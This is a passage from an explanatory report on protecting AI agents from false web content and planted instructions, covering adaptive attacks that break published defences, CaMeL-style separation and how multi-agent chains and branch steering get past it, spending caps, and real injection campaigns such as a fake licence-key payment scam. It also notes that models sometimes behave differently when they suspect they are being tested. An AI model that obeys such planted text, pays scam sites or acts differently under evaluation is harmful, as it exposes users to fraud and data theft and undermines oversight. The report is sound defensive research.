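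Even a working version of meta-execution would offer little protection against a false dose planted in a page. Meta-execution is meant for inputs that make an agent reason badly, but a false page can mislead an agent even when its reasoning is sound.

Christiano's measure is useful even without his method, because it changes what testers should look for. To learn how hard an agent is to defeat, a tester has to let someone try to defeat it, then record how much effort that took.

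### Old attacks and new ones

Designers have tested many published defences only against a fixed set of known attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence. A team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of these defences guard against planted instructions, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

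For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Three defences against planted instructions illustrate the change:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
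| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Programs that screen text for attacks did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and 71 percent of the adaptive attacks succeeded even against the most resistant, PIGuard. The researchers still consider such filters useful as one layer of protection, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

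The attackers in this study could use a lot of computing power, and when they attacked a filter, they received its confidence score after each attempt, which someone writing a web page would rarely see. These were considerable advantages, but they don't fully explain the attacks' success. Against a defence called MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95 percent with full knowledge.

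Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results refute the claims of near-zero risk, but they don't measure difficulty in Christiano's sense, because a defence broken after ten attempts could have the same final score as one broken after a thousand.

Automated attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The team ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded in every case. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so this doesn't mean a typical participant could have broken them all.

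Public contests against complete agents had a similar outcome. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reported that contestants on Gray Swan's platform broke all 50 of the agents they attacked, which came from 10 leading laboratories. They produced 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 25 chats. A test that stopped after a few chats might well have found nothing, even though every agent eventually failed. Between 15 and 50 percent of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker can practise on one agent before attacking another.

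### An attacker that learns from each round

The adaptive attacks above dealt mostly with instructions and forbidden requests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, studied false content, using an attacking program that improved over several rounds. They gave five models 100 questions from each of three sets and added forged documents to the agents' search results. The agents searched a stored collection of web pages, so the results could not change for unrelated reasons.

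Two fixed attacks served as a baseline. FactSwap altered the answers in genuine documents, while AuthChain wrote a new document for each question. The evolving attack kept a pool of up to ten strategies and revised them based on which attempts had succeeded.

Wang and colleagues ran the test under two conditions, Evo and Sync. In Evo, the attacker improves its strategies while the agent keeps its defence from the previous round. In the first round, the agent has no information about the attack. In Sync, the agent's prompt also includes a description of the attacker's current strategies.

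They count an answer as accurate only if it is correct and the forged document did not interfere with the reasoning behind it, as judged by an AI model. They separately report how often the agent accepted the forgery as evidence and how often it refused to answer because the documents contradicted each other. The table gives these results for two of the models on HotpotQA, with the fixed attacks in the Evo condition. Each cell lists accuracy, forgeries accepted and refusals, in that order, as percentages.

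| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 88 | 92 |
| FactSwap | 67 / 8 / 18 | 85 / 4 / 2 |
| AuthChain | 37 / 55 / 8 | 66 / 28 / 2 |
| Evolving, round 1, agent not informed | 11 / 24 / 65 | 30 / 12 / 57 |
| Evolving, round 1, agent informed | 11 / 7 / 82 | 82 / 3 / 13 |
| Evolving, round 3, agent informed | 13 / 11 / 75 | 82 / 2 / 12 |

DeepSeek answered about two thirds of the questions correctly under the FactSwap attack, but only 11 percent under the evolving attack. A developer who had tested it only against FactSwap would have overestimated its accuracy under the evolving attack.

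Most of that fall in DeepSeek's accuracy came from refusals. It accepted the forgery 24 percent of the time under the evolving attack, compared with 55 percent under AuthChain. On all three question sets, all five models accepted more forgeries under AuthChain than in the first round of the evolving attack. A refusal can also do harm, but a patient whose agent declines to name a dose is usually in less danger than one whose agent names the wrong dose.

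This is probably because Wang and colleagues scored a strategy as successful if the agent either accepted the forgery or refused to answer, so the program didn't favor deception over causing refusals. Someone who wanted agents to recommend a harmful dose would select only strategies that made agents accept the forgery. The study therefore doesn't show how many falsehoods an evolving attack could get agents to believe.

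Telling the agent about the attack helped GLM far more than DeepSeek. GLM's accuracy rose from 30 to 82 percent, close to its 92 percent with no attack. DeepSeek accepted fewer forgeries but refused more often instead, so its accuracy stayed at 11 percent. On the other question sets, informing GLM in the first round brought its accuracy to only 57 and 49 percent. Developers also seldom know the attacker's current strategies. On HotpotQA, however, GLM still scored 78 percent in the second round when given a description of the previous round's strategies, so somewhat outdated information can help.

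Much of the evolving attack's advantage came from its initial strategies, which an AI model had drawn from successful and unsuccessful attempts on training questions. The researchers also tested a version that kept those strategies unchanged. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-Max's accuracy was 23 percent under the unchanged version and 20 percent under the evolving one, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. Qwen-Turbo's accuracy was 38 percent under the unchanged version and 28 percent under the evolving one. For Qwen3-Max at least, learning from how agents had responded seems to have mattered more than the further refinement.

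### What a test can still establish

A successful attack sets a lower bound on an agent's vulnerability. If testers get past its defences in 20 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts, an attacker with the same access and resources can do at least as well by copying them. The true figure may be much higher. A failed attack doesn't set an upper bound, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

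Tests can also compare agents if attackers make the same effort against each. The rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 both cover up to 15 attempts on the same benchmark, so they are good evidence that the newer model is harder to attack in that way. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who makes a thousand attempts or uses false content. The comparison also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Anthropic's newest models more often suspect that they are being evaluated than its other recent models do, which the company says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

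A ranking from one test can reverse in another. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.1 had an accuracy of 66 percent against AuthChain, and Kimi-K2.5 had 52 percent. Against the first round of the evolving attack, with neither model informed, Kimi led with 45 percent to GLM's 30. When both were informed, GLM led again, with 82 percent to Kimi's 50. A buyer who saw only one of these comparisons could choose the wrong model for the attackers it would face. A useful report therefore states how many attempts the attackers made, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they received, and whether the agent had any warning.

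With that information, a developer can estimate whether an attack would be profitable. Suppose a fraudster spends £5,000 finding a page that works and gains £10 from each deceived agent. The fraudster has to deceive 500 agents to recover the cost. That requires about 11,000 agents to read the page if it deceives 4.7 percent of them, but 250,000 if it deceives 0.2 percent, which gives the developer much longer to notice the fraud and block the page. A lower success rate can therefore discourage attackers who need many victims, though it doesn't rule out any single attack. It offers much less protection to a user from whom a fraudster could take £5,000 at once.

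## Do checking and containment work against both?

Some safeguards don't depend on how often sources are wrong. A developer can have the agent check each result before using it, or limit what the agent can do so that even a completely false result causes little damage. Both help with honest errors, but whether they also stop an attacker depends on details that hardly matter when nobody is trying to get past them.

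### Checksums and keyed codes

A device that sends data over a network usually attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the data if the numbers differ. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so randomly corrupted data will pass about once in 4.3 billion cases.

Someone who can replace both a message and its checksum can always make them match. Suppose the checksum is the sum of the message's digits, so "10 mg" has the checksum 1. If interference turns the message into "40 mg", the digits add up to 4 and the receiver rejects it. But someone who wants the receiver to believe 45 mg can send "45 mg" with the checksum 9. Real checksums are more complicated, but the method is public, so a forger can calculate the right one.

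A message authentication code can detect both accidental corruption and forgery. The sender calculates it from the message and a secret key that only the sender and receiver know. Corrupted data will almost never match its code, and a forger without the key can do no better than guess the code.

Hiding an ordinary checksum doesn't have the same effect. Wired Equivalent Privacy, an early security protocol for Wi-Fi, encrypted its checksums. But a given change to a message always changed the checksum in the same way, so an attacker could alter a message and adjust the encrypted checksum to match without learning the key. Interference would hardly ever have made both changes together, so the flaw mattered only for deliberate tampering.

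In general, a check works against an adversary only if the adversary can't satisfy it with a bad output. For a noisy source, the developer needs to know how likely an output is to be both bad and accepted. For an adversarial source, the developer needs to know whether X, the set of content the author can publish, contains a bad output that the author can find and the check will accept. The keyed code works because nobody without the key can work out the valid code for the false 45 mg message, even though one exists.

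### Checks an agent can run

Some results are easy to check. Suppose an agent asks a tool for the prime factors of 1,001 and gets 11 × 91. The answer is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, but an agent that only multiplies the factors will accept it, since the product is correct. If the agent also tests whether each factor is prime, it will catch any wrong answer, whether from a bug or an attacker, because the two tests cover the whole claim.

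Code is harder to check. Suppose a tool supplies a program that converts a child's weight into a dose. If the tool also supplies the tests, a dishonest author can write ones that the bad program passes. The developer's own tests are much better evidence, but they cover only the weights the developer tried. If an honest error affects 5 percent of weights, 100 random tests will miss it about 0.6 percent of the time. A dishonest author can confine the fault to one weight, such as 23.7 kg. If the program accepts 500 different weights, testing 100 of them at random will miss that fault 80 percent of the time.

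The developer could test all 500 weights here, but most programs accept far too many inputs for that. A formal proof can cover every input, but it proves only the statement someone wrote down. If that statement contains the wrong dose per kilogram, a program proven to match it will give the wrong dose. The agent must also run unfamiliar code in isolation, since the code could do damage before any test finishes.

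An agent can't recompute the correct dose of a drug, but it can authenticate the publisher of a page that states the dose. Authentication can show that the page came from the drug regulator's site and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the page is right. The outdated documents that misled models in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues all derived from official sources, so authentication would not have protected against them. Authentication also doesn't show who wrote each part of a page. A genuine pharmacy's site may carry a stranger's review or an advertiser's banner.

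Authentication also has to rest on something that a page's author can't imitate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes this argument about commands. If an agent obeys any text that looks like a message from its operator, anyone can command it by writing such text. The paper therefore calls for a tag that a trusted component outside the model verifies. An agent that trusts a page because it displays the regulator's name and logo makes a similar mistake, since anyone can copy those. It is safer for ordinary software to confirm the web address and pass the result to the agent separately from the page.

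### Fact-checks and source warnings

Most claims on the web can't be checked completely, so an agent has to look for other evidence. Schlichtkrull proposed that agents borrow the methods of automated fact-checking. An agent would decide which claims are worth checking, search for evidence, examine the source's reliability, judge the claim, and explain its decision to the user.

In the same October 2025 paper, Schlichtkrull measured how much this kind of evidence helps. He used Claude Opus 4 to draft 60 fictional scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products, and edited them for plausibility. In each, an agent researching a topic for a user had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. He then repeated the test, adding a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both. The table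 gives the share of attacks that six of the 19 models passed on to the user.

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (high) | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

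Without protection, the 19 models relayed between 61.7 and 98.3 percent of the attacks. They did worst on charity fraud, where the average was 99.5 percent, and best on finance, at 71.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 relayed none of the ten healthcare documents but all ten of the charity ones. Larger models were not reliably safer. The smallest Llama model relayed fewer attacks than the larger Llama models, or tied with them at zero, whether it had no protection, a source warning or a fact-check.

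These models are now more than a year old, and the protections were better than a real agent could expect. Schlichtkrull wrote each fact-check and source warning himself, so they were always available and always correct. He notes that the best automated systems correctly verify only 60 to 65 percent of real claims. Suppose a fact-checker finds the refutation 60 percent of the time and finds nothing otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4 would then pass on

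0.6 × 15.0% + 0.4 × 61.7% = 33.7%

of the attacks, which is more than twice the rate with a perfect fact-checker. The true figure could be higher, because a real fact-checker may also endorse a false claim.

The results cover only misleading documents. An agent that discarded every document with a warning attached would score perfectly, even if it also discarded honest ones. The test shows that models act on warnings, but not whether they can tell a justified warning from a false one.

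Source warnings worked better than fact-checks for all 19 models, but a dishonest publisher with a bad reputation can easily avoid them by starting a new website, which has no reputation. Schlichtkrull suggests that agents consult databases of existing fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. This should work well against a popular rumour or a widely copied mistake, but a falsehood newly written for one question won't be in any database.

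Charity fraud can be hard to catch by checking, because people give most in the days after a disaster, when an agent may have to act before reliable information about a new charity exists.

### When the attacker also writes the evidence

A fact-checking agent usually searches the same web where it found the suspicious page. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that an attacker could plant false material in the sources a fact-checker consults, or design claims that fact-checkers tend to get wrong. The attacker could also publish false warnings about an honest clinic, so that agents reject a correct dose.

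Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested cross-checks against an attacker who could shape the evidence. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, using a perception model that looks at a screenshot and reports where to click. One cross-check compared that report with the web page's underlying code, and another used a different model to confirm it.

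The researchers gave their attacker control of only an advertising banner. In one attack, the banner contained a fake cookie notice that led to the attacker's site. The check against the page's code caught this in static Google banners, because the code labelled the area as an advertisement. It failed on another type of banner, where a cookie frame replaced that label. In the other attack, small changes to the banner's pixels made the perception model return a plausible explanation and the wrong place to click. The second model failed to catch this even when the researchers made it so cautious that it raised many false alarms.

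If two checks each miss 10 percent of honest errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss about 1 percent. This calculation fails when an attacker wrote what both checks examine, because the attacker can look for content that passes both. A second check is therefore worth much more when it uses evidence the attacker can't change, such as the regulator's record. Certified voting schemes such as RobustRAG similarly assume that the attacker can't change most of the useful passages.

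### Keeping instructions apart from data

Containment allows for the possibility that an agent believes something false, and limits the consequences. The best-developed version for agents prevents them from following instructions in outside text.

Ordinary computers have a similar protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how a computer can keep programs in memory it may execute but not overwrite, and data in memory it may overwrite but not execute. If an attacker gets malicious code into the data, the computer won't run it. Language models don't separate instructions from data this way, so designers have to build that separation around them.

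CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan step by step. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing that the tools return. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a drug's adult dose and email it to a nurse. The plan might be:

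1. Search for a page about the drug's adult dose.
2. Ask the quarantined model which dose the page gives.
3. Email that dose to the nurse.

The quarantined model reads the page but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, makes each tool call, and labels every value with its origin. It can also use those labels to enforce policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

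If the page tells AI systems to send the patient's records to a stranger, the agent won't send them, because its plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never saw the page. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection in the page can only change the value stored in a variable. But the dose is such a value, so if the page wrongly gives 45 mg, whether as a lie or an honest misprint, the agent will follow its plan and email 45 mg to the nurse.

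The outside text can also affect which part of the plan runs. If the plan is to order tablets when the dose is above 20 mg and otherwise do nothing, a false page can trigger the order. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their fake cookie notice was an example. Most plans for browsing the web include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't have to add one. CaMeL still limits the attacker to actions already in the plan, which is a considerable restriction when none of them is dangerous.

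The labels can help with false content if a policy uses them. A developer could forbid the agent from ordering any dose whose value didn't come from the regulator's site. A stranger's page could then affect what the agent tells the user, but not what it orders. An error in the regulator's record would still get through, because the policy depends on where the value came from, not whether it is right.

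### When one agent instructs another

The separation has to hold throughout the system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent passed work to one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

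The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to email the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when it protected each agent separately, and never with the two channels.

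A clean result like this covers only attacks similar to those tested. GPT-5.5 also had no failures without CaMeL protection, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that better attacks might have worked. A stronger reason to trust the two channels is that their design rules out a whole type of attack, however the attacker words it.

That reason holds only if the software is correct. Suppose a plan sets a variable called "urgent" to no, and changes it to yes if a web page reports an emergency. If the page reports nothing, the variable stays at no, but its value depends on the page either way. CaMeL's interpreter can miss this kind of dependence and leave the variable labelled as trusted. The two-channel version has the same gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of such systems, changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. A real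 interpreter has that guarantee only if it tracks every dependence that the model does.

### What separation costs

An agent that can't react freely to what it reads completes fewer tasks. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance, and AgentDojo covers office work, banking, messaging and travel.

| Test and source | Agent or policy | Without separation | With separation |
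|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5, CaMeL | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, CaMeL | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1, CaMeL | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, CaMeL | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| AgentDojo, *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max, CaMeL | 66.3% | 43.1% |
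| AgentDojo, *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Rules on where data came from | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, *Formal Policy Enforcement* | FIDES | 83.7% | 33.2% |

The AgentDojo results come from *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, and from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). FIDES, a related design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks how untrusted and confidential data spread through an agent's work. In the comparison of policies, FIDES cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.6 percent. The looser rules cut it to 0.9 percent and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, so the further loss of completed tasks under FIDES brought little extra protection against these particular attacks.

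Peters-Gill and colleagues found that more capable models tended to lose less performance, though Claude Fable 5 lost much more than GPT-5.5. Using a computer through its screen is harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, their system succeeded on 28 percent at the first attempt and 57 percent within five attempts.

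Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planning model committed to a plan before seeing any data. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's plan went ahead unchanged.

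That second kind of failure is an honest error, and the separation made it harder to catch. Agents often recover from one bad result because they keep searching and can change course when something looks odd. A fixed plan leaves them much less room to do this. A developer can write checks into the plan, but only for anticipated problems. Separation can therefore protect an agent against planted instructions while making it worse at handling ordinary mistakes.

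### Limits on what an agent can lose

A more direct kind of containment limits the harm itself. *ToolFence* does this for actions such as payments. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model called the compiler turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions. In the paper's example, the user authorizes one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay. Tool output then leads the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory. A monitor that uses no language model compares the proposal with the list, finds that the recipient doesn't match, and blocks the payment. The monitor also reserves the single authorized payment before it goes out, so two agents can't both make it.

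Some details can't come from the user's request. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number may be on the invoice. *ToolFence* can require that the number came from a particular field of that document, but a fraudster who wrote the invoice chose what to put in that field. The system can also grant new permissions during a task, and the reviewer that approves them may be another language model. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against Qwen3-max with *ToolFence*. On a set of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4 percent succeeded with *ToolFence*, compared with 76.3 percent without a defence.

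A simple cap on payments needs no judgement about recipients. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of at most $5 each, and honest errors send 1 percent of them to the wrong place. The average loss is at most

$5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = $50

The actual loss will vary, but if the errors are independent, it will exceed $100 less than 0.2 percent of the time. An adversary who succeeds on every payment takes

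$5 × 1,000 = $5,000

The cap limits each payment equally well against honest error and deliberate deception. But the $50 figure also depends on the 1 percent error rate, and an adversary has no reason to keep to that rate.

The developer therefore needs a limit on the total as well. A limit on all spending may be too high to help. If the 1,000 legitimate payments average $3, the agent needs a budget of $3,000, and an attacker could take all of it. A lower limit on payments to recipients the user hasn't approved would reduce the possible loss. If that limit is $100 in total, a stranger can take at most $100, and payments to approved recipients continue as usual.

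An attacker will look for whatever a limit doesn't count. They can get around a cap on each payment by taking many payments, and around a cap on each recipient by using many accounts, much as one participant in a peer-to-peer network can present many identities. A daily limit of $100 still allows $36,500 in a year. A limit for each user does little to protect the company that runs the agents, because an attacker who reaches 10,000 users can take $100 from each, or $1 million in total. The company needs its own limit across all users, or a way to notice when thousands of agents suddenly start paying the same unfamiliar recipient.

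The time it takes to notice a problem matters just as much. If an agent makes 40 payments an hour at up to $5 each, an attacker can take $200 in one hour and $4,800 in a day. These limits should also hold whether or not the agent agrees to them. If the agent can raise its own cap when it sees a good reason, an attacker can get the cap raised by putting a convincing reason on a false page.

### Low stakes and high stakes

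Whether such limits are enough depends on how much harm one action can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic, and the aim is then good average performance. In a high-stakes setting, catastrophic outcomes are possible, so avoiding the worst failures matters most.

A $5 payment is low-stakes by this definition, but an adversary can cause a thousand small losses at once, so the developer also has to estimate how much damage could build up before someone intervened. If a limit on total losses keeps that damage acceptable even when the agent is often fooled, the developer can use the average error rate to plan for honest mistakes and the limit to plan for attacks.

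This reasoning fails in a high-stakes setting, even for honest errors. An agent that orders medicine for 1,000 patients and gets 1 percent of the doses dangerously wrong will endanger about ten people. No budget makes that acceptable, and a refund can't reverse the harm. Similarly, once an agent has sent private medical records to a stranger, no later limit can bring them back.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed adversarial training for such settings. Developers generate examples that make a model fail, then train the model on them. This may make failures rarer and harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the harm from those that remain. To do that, the developer has to remove the dangerous action or require a check before it that the page's author can't influence. For example, a person can approve each order, but the approval adds little if that person sees only the agent's summary of the false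 page. A pharmacist with access to the regulator's record is much better placed to catch the error.

A fixed limit can sometimes work against both error and deception. In the earlier example, doses above 20 mg did harm, but the developer's check let 45 mg through. An ordering system that refuses anything above 20 mg stops every overdose, whether the figure came from a misplaced decimal point or from an attacker who had studied the agent for months. A pharmacist has to set that maximum for each drug before the agent reads anything, and many patients will need different limits. The maximum also doesn't protect against a page that gives a dose too low to work.

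## When should an agent assume that a source is hostile?

Every check takes time or computation, so a developer has to decide which sources justify one. Pages written to attack AI agents are rare on the web as a whole, but an agent may encounter them more often than that suggests, because attackers can put them where agents will look. Attackers have the most reason to do so where agents handle money or private data.

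### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The company looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to pick out suspicious cases, and had people review the results. It found pranks, requests about how to summarize a page, promotion for businesses, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Some of the instructions were for stealing data or deleting files on the user's computer, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

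The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. Google didn't publish the page counts, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One gave complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another, hidden in a page's footer, asked AI systems to credit the site's author and to keep inserting the word "cows". Forcepoint found these cases by searching for known phrases, so they don't show how common such instructions are. Sewani took the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organized tooling, although people copying a joke from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*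 reports that neither of the companies it covered found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl archived in October 2025. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. They added cases from two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which gave them 15,387 instructions to classify. Some have more than one purpose and count in more than one row.

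| What the instruction tries to do | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secret data | 13 | 10 |

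Site operators had put about four fifths of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, often to interfere with programs that copy their content. A few authors can also account for a large share of such counts. One instruction for AI systems to send their users to a particular website appeared 1,262 times on a single site.

The number of planted instructions is probably higher. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unfamiliar wording and other languages. A site can also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows an archive. Both scans looked only for instructions, so neither would have found a page that just stated an invented drug dose.

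### Two criminal campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, reported by early July 2026, that were more clearly criminal. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for requests-secure-v2, a supposed Python code library. Its creators had filled the site with search keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for the library. In hidden text, they told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay for it.

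Zscaler, a security company, gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid the scam site: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test doesn't show how often agents in use would pay. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so there is no evidence that a real agent fell for the scam.

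The second campaign used a web address similar to that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and imitated its site. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake was the official site and that they should rank it first. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given it with other websites that didn't include the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake alone. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. In this test, one reference that the attacker couldn't alter was enough to prevent the error, but Zscaler had already found that reference for the agent.

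Indirect prompt injection attacks may become more common. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for them.

### Sellers, propagandists and site owners

Many of the people who write for AI readers want to sell or promote something. Among the promotional instructions for agents that Khodayari and colleagues found, 1,040 praised a product or other content, 542 demanded that AI systems cite the page, and 48 recommended a job candidate. The people who write these instructions don't seem to adapt quickly, since 65.8 percent of the archived pages in the study already had planted instructions a year earlier. They could adapt faster if promotion becomes more automated. Google found one elaborate example that a search-optimization program seemed to have generated.

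A seller can also target AI readers without planting instructions, by rewriting a page so that AI search tools are more likely to quote it. This may help the user if the seller only makes the information clearer. But a seller who keeps whichever claims agents repeat is adapting the page to agents, which makes it more like an adversarial source.

Tool descriptions are almost by definition aimed at agents, and those in a catalogue are written by people who want agents to choose their tool. Zhan and colleagues note that an attacker can write an attractive description to get agents to call a tool. They consider tampering with tool output most feasible where agents pick third-party tools from a catalogue, less feasible through web search, and least feasible where an agent works in isolation with a fixed set of tools. A seller who can see how often agents call a tool can keep revising its description.

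A tool may also change after an agent starts using it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a tool whose author released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. A developer who inspected any of those earlier versions would have found nothing wrong.

State propaganda can fall into more than one category. Suppose a government publishes the same false account of a war on hundreds of websites. If it writes only for people, an agent may still repeat the account, but the government isn't responding to agents. If it checks what chatbots say about the war and publishes more articles wherever they contradict its account, it is an adaptive adversary. The harm to any one reader may be slight, so no single user has much reason to check the account, even though the combined harm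 to millions could be serious.

Website owners who plant instructions to keep AI systems away usually have nothing against the agent's user. But if the agent obeys and returns a page of random numbers, the user still doesn't get an answer. A web page with such instructions counts as adversarial under the definition used here, though it rarely justifies an extensive check.

### A rule for deciding when to check

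A developer can compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let h be the probability that the source is hostile, L the avoidable loss, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

h × L > c

For example, a 0.1 percent chance of losing $500 justifies any check that costs less than $0.50.

The avoidable loss, L, is the amount the check would save on average if the source were hostile. It can be much less than the amount at stake. If $500 is at stake, the agent would recognize half of all hostile pages without the check, and the check catches 80 percent of the rest, then L is 0.5 × 0.8 × $500 = $200. The check is then worth at most $0.20.

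Many checks are more valuable because they also catch honest errors. Suppose that 2 percent of pages contain a mistake that would cost the user $20, and that the check would catch it. This adds 0.02 × $20 = $0.40 per page to the $0.20 from catching attacks, for a total of $0.60. Most of the check's value comes from catching ordinary mistakes, so the developer can justify it without knowing much about attackers. A filter that looks only for planted instructions would miss these mistakes.

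The rule works best for losses that can be measured in money and that a user could occasionally afford. It is a poor way to decide whether to risk a patient's life, where a fixed limit on what the agent can do is safer.

An attacker can also exploit the rule by keeping each loss small. Even if an agent thought the $3 licence fee had a 10 percent chance of being a scam, the expected loss would be $0.30, so a $0.50 check would not seem worthwhile. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen prices of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

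A company that runs many agents can avoid this problem by sharing checks among them. If it spends $20 investigating a new payee and shares the result with 10,000 agents, the check costs a fifth of a cent per agent. The company should therefore apply the rule to its total possible loss, which may be large even when every payment is small.

### Why the web-wide rate is the wrong probability

The count by Khodayari and colleagues can't supply the missing value of h, because it gives the share of hostile pages in an archive, and the developer needs the chance that the page in front of the agent is hostile. A developer who used the count anyway, at 8 pages in a million, would calculate an expected loss of 0.4 cents on a $500 task and conclude that almost no check was worth making.

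An agent's risk of opening a hostile page depends on what it searches for. The fake documentation was one site among millions, but its creators had designed it to appear at the top of the results for requests-secure-v2, so an agent that searched for that name may have been very likely to open it. The same site posed practically no risk to an agent checking tomorrow's weather.

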